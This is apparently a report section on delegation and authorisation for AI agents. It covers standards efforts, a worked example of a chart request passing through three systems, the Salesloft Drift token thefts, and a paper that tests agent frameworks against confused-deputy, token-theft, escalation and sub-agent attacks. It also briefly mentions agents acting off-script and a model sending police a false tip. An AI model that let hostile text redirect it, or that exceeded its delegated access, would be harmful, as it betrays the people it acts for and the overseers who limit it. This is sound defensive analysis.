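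Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the access-control company Gluu, considers authentication largely solved and authorisation much harder. In Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he says the right authorisation decision can depend on matters unrelated to the agent, such as an agreement between two organisations about shared data. No general-purpose format could list all such conditions.

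The objection is correct about the permission itself, but a grant also contains information that means the same thing in any industry. Even if the charting firm has no idea what "totals.read" means, it can learn from a common record that the finance agent is acting for somebody else, that the authority ends at 10:05 and that the agent may not pass it on. The firm could then refuse an expired request or decline to hire a subcontractor.

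Individual industries can then agree on their own permissions, which is easiest where the actions are few and standard. Payments are a good example because everyone understands an amount, a payee and a deadline. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent bought a cup of coffee in a live transaction, and Mastercard's system produced a record of what the consumer had authorised. Mastercard also lets businesses set permitted purchases and spending limits for their agents, and enforces those limits at the point of payment. Permissions would be much harder to standardise for an open-ended task such as "find out why sales fell".

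Governments have thought about the contents of a grant for a long time, since people have always acted for companies, children and elderly parents. The World Bank advises countries on digital identity systems, and its specialist Marie Eichholtzer set out in November 2026 what every grant should record. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* gives the list:

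- the principal, the grantor and the actor
- the permitted acts and their limits
- whether the actor may act individually or only jointly with others
- the grant's validity and current status
- whether the actor may delegate further

Most of this matches the questions that existing standards answer only in part, but the entry on joint action is an addition. Many companies require two directors to approve a large payment, and an agent that holds a grant from one of them should not be able to make the payment alone. Liu and colleagues define no record field specifically for this requirement, although a policy program could express it.

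Eichholtzer also described three ways for a service to check a grant, only one of which requires the agent to carry it. The service can keep the authorisation record itself. It can ask an authoritative source, as Finnish services do when they use the Suomi.fi system to confirm that one person may act for another. Or it can accept signed evidence that the agent presents. Asking a central source makes a grant easy to cancel because there is only one copy. Signed evidence works without a connection, but the service may not learn of a cancellation in time. A country with a good register might therefore need only a standard way to query it, which would be easier to agree on than a portable record of every handoff.

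### Recording a grant and recording an intention

Dominic Forrest, the chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, wants to ensure that an agent's action is both authorised and "actually what you intended it to do". Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports his remarks from an industry conference. A delegation format can help much more with authorisation than with intention. For example, Ana may authorise a chart of third-quarter sales when she really wants to know which region is in trouble, and an agent could produce the chart without showing her that.

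Liu and colleagues include an optional plain-language summary of the operation. Signatures protect the summary from later changes but don't guarantee that it's accurate. If the assistant's model writes the summary, an attacker who misleads the model can also influence what a later reader takes to be Ana's intention.

A grant can be useful without capturing everything Ana wants. A spending limit on a company card can stop an employee from buying a car without specifying which lunch to buy. Similarly, a grant for regional totals would keep names out of Ana's chart even if the finance agent misunderstood the chart's purpose. Advocates of new formats weaken their case by promising "verifiable intent", because people may then expect the record to show that an agent did the right thing.

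Systems can get closer to a person's intention by asking them. Forrest's company has published software that checks for a live human face before accepting an approval, since an agent that holds a password or passkey could otherwise approve its own request. Liu and colleagues let the authorisation server require approval when an agent hands work to an unfamiliar agent, does something risky or crosses into another company. These are sensible times to ask, but in a long chain they could arise at nearly every step. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work in the cybersecurity division of the US standards agency NIST, warned at the same conference against "consent exhaustion". Someone who approves thirty requests in a morning has probably stopped reading them, so the later approvals are weak evidence of what that person intended.

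### Exposing the person behind the agent

A record that follows a request through six companies also reveals information about the person who made it to each of them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of a traveller who wants a flight that accommodates a medical condition, fits a budget and allows time for a job interview that the traveller's employer doesn't know about. A detailed grant could reveal all three, while ordinary web tracking might reveal only visits to airline websites.

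Flanagan mainly argues that a service can establish an agent's authority without learning whose authority it is, as a cinema does when it checks a ticket. The charting firm needs to know that Ana's employer approved the job, but not her name. The greater danger is an identifier that stays the same everywhere, because services can use it to combine what each of them knows. Indicio, which sells digital credentials, makes a similar complaint about agents that show the same key to every website. It adds that if services check agents against a central list, whoever runs the list can see every booking.

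Designers can reduce this exposure. Prasad and colleagues' design lets a company hide earlier actors and replace the user's name with an alias. They suggest full disclosure for emergency changes to critical infrastructure, and disclosure of only the current actor for a bank's wire payments. But a service can't refuse a request because of an earlier actor if that actor is hidden. The design also gives each workflow an identifier that stays the same from start to finish. Two companies that took part in the same workflow could use it to match their records, though a new workflow would get a new identifier.

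The aims conflict most over records for later investigation. An auditor wants to trace a bad payment back to a person, and anything that allows this also allows tracking. A reasonable compromise would be for Ana's employer to keep the link between her alias and her name, and to disclose it only in a dispute. This would protect her from the charting firm but not from her employer, and protection from an employer may matter more to the traveller with the job interview.

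Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has proposed letting each website choose how much to ask. It published the Trusted Agent Delegation framework on November 5, 2026 with Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes four levels:

| Level | What the website can recognise |
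|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the agent |
| Session | One agent instance during one session |
| Account | The same user across sessions |
| Unique | The same user everywhere, for example through a government ID or World ID |

Cloudflare explains the need with an invented assistant called Ezra, who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which also blocks the other three clients. Under the session level, the bank could act against only that client's session, without learning anyone's name. This is an improvement that requires little personal information. The unique level is the most intrusive, and Tools for Humanity has an obvious interest in websites asking for it.

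Despite its name, the framework is mainly about identifying users, building up their reputations and making agent operators deal with abuse. It doesn't define a record of what a user has authorised. Its backers doubt that narrow permissions will be enough, because consumers may prefer an agent without limits. If they are right, many grants in any new format would let the agent do anything the user can do, and the format would pass that unrestricted permission from company to company. The problem is worse for consumers because employers can limit what their staff's agents do.

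### Whether it is too early

RFC 8693 requires services to disregard earlier actors in a delegation chain. That rule dates from January 2020, before companies had to deal with language-model agents, and Prasad and colleagues have had to write separate profiles for services that need to consider the whole chain. A format fixed in 2026 could contain similar mistakes, because designers still disagree about whether each agent should sign, how chains should branch and whether a grant needs to cover joint action.

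Waiting also has a downside, because companies keep connecting agents in the meantime. Amazon has already written its own rule requiring agents to identify themselves with a piece of text in each web request, but anyone can copy that text. Once thousands of agents support a weak private rule, a better common standard has to replace it.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026 and received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached. Galluzzo said the centre normally starts this kind of project when standards are much more mature. Respondents disagreed about whether to develop standards gradually from existing ones or start afresh, and more of them favoured the gradual approach. Their preference makes a wholly new format less likely to find users, though it doesn't prove that the gradual approach is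 better, since many respondents presumably sell products based on today's standards. NIST plans to begin with basic requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing a delegation.

In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF working group on tracing who started an action, under what authority, and how permissions changed along the way. The proposal relied mainly on existing protocols, and the only entirely new item it listed was a data model for audit records. The IETF declined the request on July 6 without publishing a reason.

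AUDIT came back to the IETF in November, in a session at its San Francisco meeting on whether to form a working group. The agenda prohibited presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour to debate the scope. It is unclear whether the session will lead to a working group. Even if it does, a common audit record would mostly help people investigate an action afterwards. A service that has to decide whether to allow the action needs the information beforehand, so the record could arrive too late.

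The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, is more worried about delay. In July 2026, with the backing of 54 governments, it launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's security standards group, argued that the work could not wait for a mature market because agents already act without proof of their authority. Debora Comparin, who co-chairs the focus group, wants to avoid repeating the history of digital identity for people, which still works poorly across borders after years of effort. The group met in Paris at the end of November and will meet in Geneva in January 2027. It will pass its reports to standards bodies because it can't issue standards.

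A small common core would avoid the worst of both risks. Engineers could agree soon on how to record the grantor, the actor, the person served and the expiry time, and leave policy languages and branching chains until they have more experience. The core would have to be compulsory, because existing standards let servers omit much of this information.

### When a standard would exist

Publishing a format doesn't make it a useful standard. The IETF published proxy certificates in 2004, but most of the internet never used them. A company deciding whether to depend on a delegation format should therefore consider more than whether it has been published.

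A delegation format needs to be adopted both by a working group that maintains the text and by services that accept the grants. Standards bodies can't make services accept them. As Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out, a standard can define what evidence an agent must leave, but governments have to decide who must comply and what happens if they don't. A large buyer or a payment network can sometimes require compliance by contract.

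Another is independent implementations. Two teams working separately from the published text should be able to build software that accepts each other's valid grants. The IETF requires at least two such implementations before it promotes a specification to its highest level, Internet Standard. If two programs write the fields of a signed record in a different order, the bytes differ and the signature fails, so both programs must first put the record into exactly the same form. Prasad and colleagues provide sample records with the correct results so that developers can check this step.

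The third is a set of conformance tests, which need to include grants that software should reject. A faulty program may accept every valid grant but also accept one that has expired, is missing a record from the middle of its chain, or gained a permission as it was passed along. Ordinary use wouldn't reveal these faults, since honest agents rarely send such grants.

No common format for delegation between agents had met all three conditions by December 2026. A format for payments may be the first to do so, because a card network can require its members to use a particular record and can test their software before letting them connect.

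## Security engineering without a common format

Until other companies' services accept a common format, Ana's company has to pass along the facts about her request itself each time the request moves from one system to another, and in some cases there is nowhere to put them.

### Ana's chart in three systems

Suppose the company has adopted most of the available remedies. Its sales database now offers ready-made regional totals, and its software has recorded Ana's request as number 4417. The record allows the finance agent, acting for Ana, to read the third-quarter totals, have the charting firm chart them, and save the chart in the sales team's folder. This permission expires at 10:05, and the charting firm may not pass the figures on.

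The finance agent then contacts three systems:

1. An MCP server stands in front of the sales database. The agent presents a token that names Ana, the assistant and the finance agent, with the request number in a field the company added.
2. The charting firm's agent accepts requests through A2A. The token for this call identifies the finance agent as a customer, and the message asks in plain English for a bar chart of four totals, "for internal use only".
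3. The company's old document archive accepts only an API key. Four programs share the key, which opens every folder.

| Fact in the record | Sales data (MCP) | Charting agent (A2A) | Archive (API key) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is Ana's | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| The finance agent is acting | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| The assistant passed the request on | Kept, for information only | Lost | Lost |
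| Company policy allowed it | Partly: the token's signature implies it | Lost | Lost |
| What the agent may do | Partly: the scope covers totals for any quarter | Only as text in the message | Lost |
| The authority ends at 10:05 | Kept | Partly: the token expires, but the firm still has the figures | Lost |
| Nobody may pass the data on | Partly: the token works only at this server | Only as text in the message | Lost |
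| The request number | Kept | Replaced by the firm's own task number | Lost |

The company could send the charting firm more of the record in an A2A extension if the firm agreed to read it, but the company has no such option with the archive.

A system can check only the facts it receives. The sales server can withhold customers' names from Ana, and the charting firm can confirm that the finance agent belongs to a customer. The archive can confirm only that the key is valid, so a hijacked finance agent could use the key to read the board's papers. Any limit specific to Ana has to take effect before the request reaches the archive.

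A company can revoke access only as precisely as its credentials allow. If Ana's manager cancels the chart at 10:02, the sales server can refuse the token, as long as it checks the company's record. The token for the charting firm covers everything the finance agent orders there, so cancelling it would stop everyone's charts. The company could ask the firm to cancel the task instead, but the firm already has the figures. The company could cut off access to the archive only by replacing the key, which would also cut off three other programs.

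An auditor would find Ana's name and the number 4417 in the sales server's log, a different number in the charting firm's log, and only the key's name in the archive's log. If the finance agent saved twenty charts in the same minute, the auditor would have to guess from the file names which chart was Ana's. Tracing a break-in would take much longer. If someone had used the key to read the board's papers, the company would have to investigate all four programs that hold it.

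The company's engineers also have to write their own tests for each border, whereas a common format could come with shared conformance tests. An update to any of the three systems could change one of the table's 24 cells without causing an error that anybody would notice, because the chart would still arrive.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Many companies had given Drift OAuth tokens for Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. In August 2025, attackers obtained those tokens and used them to copy data from August 8 until at least August 18. Google found that the thefts involved no vulnerability in Salesforce's platform (Krebs on Security, 2025). It knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected (The Hacker News, 2025).

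The Salesloft thefts did not require a model to misbehave. The customers had delegated access explicitly, so a better record of the delegation would not have stopped the thefts by itself. Binding access and refresh tokens to a key on Salesloft's own machines would have made the stolen tokens useless, unless the attackers could also use that key. Narrower permissions would have reduced the data the attackers could copy. Short-lived access tokens alone would not have been enough, because the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens and could have used them to get new access tokens.

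The security company Field Effect reports that Salesloft revoked all of Drift's connections to Salesforce on August 20, twelve days after the thefts began. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that by then the attackers had searched the records for more credentials, such as AWS access keys, and deleted their query jobs to avoid detection. They had also opened a few Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email feature.

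Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* reports that another security company advised customers to replace every credential for every application connected to Drift. A company could do this quickly only if it already had a list of them.

### What agent frameworks provide by default

A year later, NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes people setting up AI agents in much the same way. It reports that a long-lived API key is often the fastest way to get an agent working, that such keys often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that people commonly give their own passwords to agents.

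Popular software for building agents does little to discourage this. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assessed four widely used systems on the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. A well-governed agent should still be unable to exceed the authority that somebody explicitly delegated to it. They consider four threats:

- Confused deputy: hostile text leads an agent to use its legitimate authority for an attacker.
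- Token theft: an attacker copies a token and uses it from somewhere else.
- Privilege escalation: hostile text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- Compromised sub-agent: an attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the task requires.

From these they derive eight requirements.

| Requirement | Threats it addresses |
|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
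| Each handoff can only narrow authority | Confused deputy, escalation, compromised sub-agent |
| A token works only for the program that received it | Token theft |
| Tokens are short-lived | Token theft, escalation |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Token theft |
| A revocation reaches the enforcement points promptly | Confused deputy, compromised sub-agent |
| A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its delegation chain | All four, after the event |
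| Software outside the model makes every access decision | All four |

Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement essential because a hijacked model that controls access can grant it. They first built a deliberately weak system, in which the main agent passed one broad bearer token to its sub-agents and the model decided what to allow. All four attacks succeeded, inevitably, because the system met none of the requirements. The results for real frameworks are more informative, though the methods varied.

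| System | Method | Threats its defaults prevent | Requirements its defaults meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran the software with a script in place of the model | None | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | None | None |
| MCP authorisation, July 2026 | Read the specification | Token theft, partly | Short-lived tokens; five others partly |

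Only the LangGraph result comes from running a framework. A script issued tool calls outside the agent's task, and LangGraph executed them. Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in permission check in the code of CrewAI or AutoGen, which is good evidence about the defaults but doesn't demonstrate an attack.

The MCP ratings are more open to dispute because two of the paper's tables conflict. One gives MCP partial credit for key rotation and revocation but none for audit logs, and the other does the reverse. Both list MCP as not narrowing authority at each handoff.

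Developers can add the missing checks, so products built on these frameworks aren't necessarily insecure. The frameworks aren't presented as authorisation systems. Dantuluri and Sundi have a commercial interest, because both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls agents' access to tools. But they cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph.

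There is less evidence about systems in use. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. More than 40% offered tools without authentication, though some of these may not need it because they may provide only public information, such as weather forecasts. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

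*Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, from the IT services company Infosys, cites an industry survey in which machine identities outnumbered human ones by more than 80 to 1. Nearly half of the machine identities had sensitive or privileged access. This is vendor data, and it counts every automated program with a login, not just AI agents. Still, it suggests that many companies already have more credentials than anyone could review by hand.

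Public services have a similar gap. According to Biometric Update, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rates existing systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action but only partly able to establish whom an agent acts for. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

### A broker between agents and tools

Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program through which every delegation and tool call must pass. It combines existing techniques in about 160 lines of code:

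1. Each agent proves its identity with a cryptographic credential for running software.
2. A person's login provides the authority for the first token.
3. When an agent hands over part of a task, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only that part and works only for the receiving agent.
4. Before every tool call, the broker checks the token's signature, limits and holder, and whether anyone has revoked it. It then adds the delegation chain to a protected log.
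5. If someone revokes a token, the broker also refuses every token derived from it.

The broker blocked all four threats and resisted 11 attacks on its own design, such as removing a limit from a token or using a token derived from a revoked one. It also accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. This mainly rules out gross errors in the code, because nobody expects random guesses to defeat the kind of signature it uses. But an attacker who could present another agent's identity credential succeeded with a stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi had assumed that attackers couldn't present another agent's credential, and a company that adopts the design has to ensure that they can't.

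In 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with a shared bearer token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker.

The second number is the average size of the tasks they assigned. A sub-agent with permission for 500 actions could have performed 500. The useful finding is that the damage depended on the size of the task, not on how many other tools the company had.

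Like capabilities, the broker doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it has been granted. A hijacked finance agent could still save a false chart in the sales team's folder.

Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. This measurement excludes network delays and the work of running an identity system, which Dantuluri and Sundi expect to be the main overhead. They have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks they assessed, or tested it with a live model.

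It is also a solution for one organisation. The broker signs tokens with its own secret, as a macaroon's issuer does, so the charting firm could not verify a token without asking the broker. Within Ana's company, though, the experiment shows that engineers can combine existing techniques without waiting for a new standard.

### A design that companies can build now

On May 1, 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as these countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents.

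In October, NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets call for accountable agents with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. A company can still largely meet them by working through the following parts in order.

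#### Separate identities

Each agent needs its own identity so that the company can limit or remove it without affecting others. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a vendor's article, reports that NSA guidance also tells developers to keep a registry of trusted agents and refuse access to any agent not on it.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, suggests a rule for whose permissions an agent should use. An agent that does a job for the business, such as sorting all customers' support tickets, should use only its own permissions. When an agent does a task for one person, each request should carry both the agent's identity and that person's, and the agent should be able to do only what both are allowed to do.

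The finance agent is doing a task for Ana, so the second rule applies. That rule works here only because the database has ready-made totals. The ticket-sorting agent has a different weakness, because strangers write the tickets. Thakker would let it change only a ticket's routing and labels, which limits the damage a hostile ticket could do.

#### Short-lived tokens for each task

When Ana's request begins, the company's authorisation server can issue the finance agent a five-minute token for request 4417. NIST points out that many companies already run short-lived agents but don't always give them equally short-lived credentials.

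Thakker also warns that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived token is effectively a long-lived secret, and the Drift case supports this. If a task outlasts its token, software outside the agent should request the next one after confirming that the task is still active. Sender-bound tokens would add protection against theft.

#### A check on every call

An enforcement point then compares each call with the record of Ana's request. It needs the tool's name, the arguments and the destination, because permission to use the archive doesn't specify which folder the agent may write to. It should also refuse any call without a request number. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the limits by leaving the number out.

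#### Translation at each border

At each border, the company's software has to turn the record into something the next system accepts. If the next system can't enforce a limit, the software should enforce it before sending the request, or refuse to send it. For the archive this means a proxy that holds the key:

1. The finance agent asks the proxy to save a file for request 4417.
2. The proxy verifies the agent's identity and looks up the request.
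3. It confirms that the request is active and permits saving one chart in the sales team's folder.
4. It attaches the API key and sends the file to the archive.
5. It records the request number beside the archive's reply.

The finance agent never receives the key, and the archive works as it did before. In the earlier table, every fact was lost at this border. The archive still receives none of them, but the proxy has already used them all.

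Thakker considers a proxy the only way to keep such a key from an agent, but has seen proxies fail. A proxy that attaches a key to any request the agent makes is itself a confused deputy. Storing the key on the same machine as the agent gives it very little protection.

The company has to translate the delegation differently for the charting firm, because it can't enforce "do not pass these figures on" after sending them. It has to put that limit in a contract and send as little as possible. A fixed-form message with only the four region names and totals is enough, as long as the company records which of the firm's task numbers corresponds to 4417.

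#### Revocation down the chain

Every token and task that comes from Ana's request should carry the number 4417 or map to it. If her manager cancels the request, the company marks that number as cancelled, and its enforcement points refuse everything connected to it.

If enforcement points fetch the list of cancelled requests every 30 seconds, a token can keep working for up to 30 seconds after its request is cancelled. The charting firm doesn't fetch the list, so a five-minute token issued just before the cancellation could work there for almost five minutes. For a bank transfer, it would be worth having the enforcement point check the list before every call.

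Cancelling future calls also doesn't reverse completed ones. The company would have to delete the chart from the archive and ask the firm to delete the figures, and it may have no way to confirm that the firm did so.

#### Logs that agents cannot change

The enforcement point and the receiving services should write the logs, because a hijacked agent could omit or falsify records of its own actions. Each entry should include the request number, the person, the agent, the tool, the decision and the version of the policy used to make it. It should not include the token, since anyone who could read the log could then try to use that token.

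Companies should also keep these logs for longer than an incident is likely to stay hidden. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives examples of long delays in 2026. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. A company that deleted its logs after a month could not have used them to investigate either incident.

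Establishing what caused an incident can be as hard as establishing what the agents did. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published practices for handling incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their definition covers only actions that nobody instructed. It excludes actions caused by prompt injection, which it counts as an instruction.

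Suppose the finance agent tried to open the board's papers. To find out whether hostile text caused the attempt, investigators would need to know what the model had read as well as which calls it made. But storing everything a model reads would create another collection of confidential data. A reasonable compromise is to record the source and version of each document the model read, and leave the contents in the original system under its existing permissions.

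### One gateway or a check in every service

The company could put these checks in one gateway that all its agents must use, or build them into each service. A gateway is quicker to introduce, because engineers write the rules once and can protect an archive they can't modify. It also receives every call in a session, so it can block forbidden pairs of actions across services. The October practices recommend routing agents' traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations.

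A gateway can't protect a resource that agents can reach by another route. If a copy of the archive's key remains in an old configuration file, a hijacked agent could find it and call the archive directly. The gateway also becomes the most valuable target in the company. In Thakker's words, a proxy "doesn't remove an agent's authority. It concentrates it". If the gateway fails, the company has to choose between stopping all its agents and letting their calls through unchecked.

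Services can make decisions that a gateway can't, because they hold the data. The sales database can detect that a regional total covers only one customer. To detect this, a gateway would need its own copy of the sales records, which could also leak. A check in the database also keeps working if an attacker gets past the gateway. But a company with forty services would have to build forty checks and keep their rules consistent, and no service would have a record of what an agent had done in the others.

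Ana's company should probably use a gateway for every call and add a second check in the sales database, where a mistake would do the most harm. The database should verify the signed token that names Ana, because an attacker who controlled the gateway could forge an unsigned statement about her. The gateway and database can keep their rules consistent by consulting the same policy service through AuthZEN, a specification NIST mentions for this purpose. The archive can't make such a check, so the company has to block every network route to it except the one through the gateway.

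### How often to ask a person

Someone could argue that a person should approve whatever the rules don't cover, because software will never anticipate every case. NIST agrees that people have a role, but in its August post it warns of consent fatigue. It compares the problem to attacks in which someone sends login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim approves one. An agent that constantly asks for approval can get its user into the habit of granting it, even without an attacker.

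If Ana makes ten requests a day and the finance agent asks for her approval at all three systems each time, she has to answer 30 questions a day. A department of 50 people like her would have to answer 1,500, nearly all about harmless charts. An attempt to send customers' names to a stranger would look much like the rest.

Software can answer most of these questions from existing policy. A person is more useful when the policy doesn't give an answer and the action would be hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new supplier. The approval prompt should then show the amount and recipient from the call, not from a summary by the agent's model. The approval should apply only to that exact call, since the CoreBreak flaws showed the risk of not checking a call against its approval.

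Another option is to approve a plan once, before the agent starts. NIST mentions that model providers are developing "flight plans" of this kind. Ana could answer one question instead of three by approving a plan to read the totals, send them to the charting firm and save the result. The gateway would then refuse anything else. Approving a plan works less well for an investigation, where the agent can't predict its later steps and a plan broad enough to cover them would hardly limit it.

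Companies can also use their existing reviews. Thakker would let an infrastructure agent propose and test a change, but would apply it only after it passed the same review as a human engineer's change. This adds no prompts, and the reviewer already has the time and knowledge to judge the change.

Asking the user questions can itself be dangerous. MCP has a feature called elicitation for requesting more information from the user in the middle of a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to ask for a password, which would let an agent impersonate the user. MCP's rules advise against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a user who has already answered many ordinary questions may well answer a request for a password too.

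The six agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. They also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent. If Ana wants the same chart every quarter, an ordinary scheduled report could produce it from the ready-made totals, with no model to hijack and no authority to delegate.
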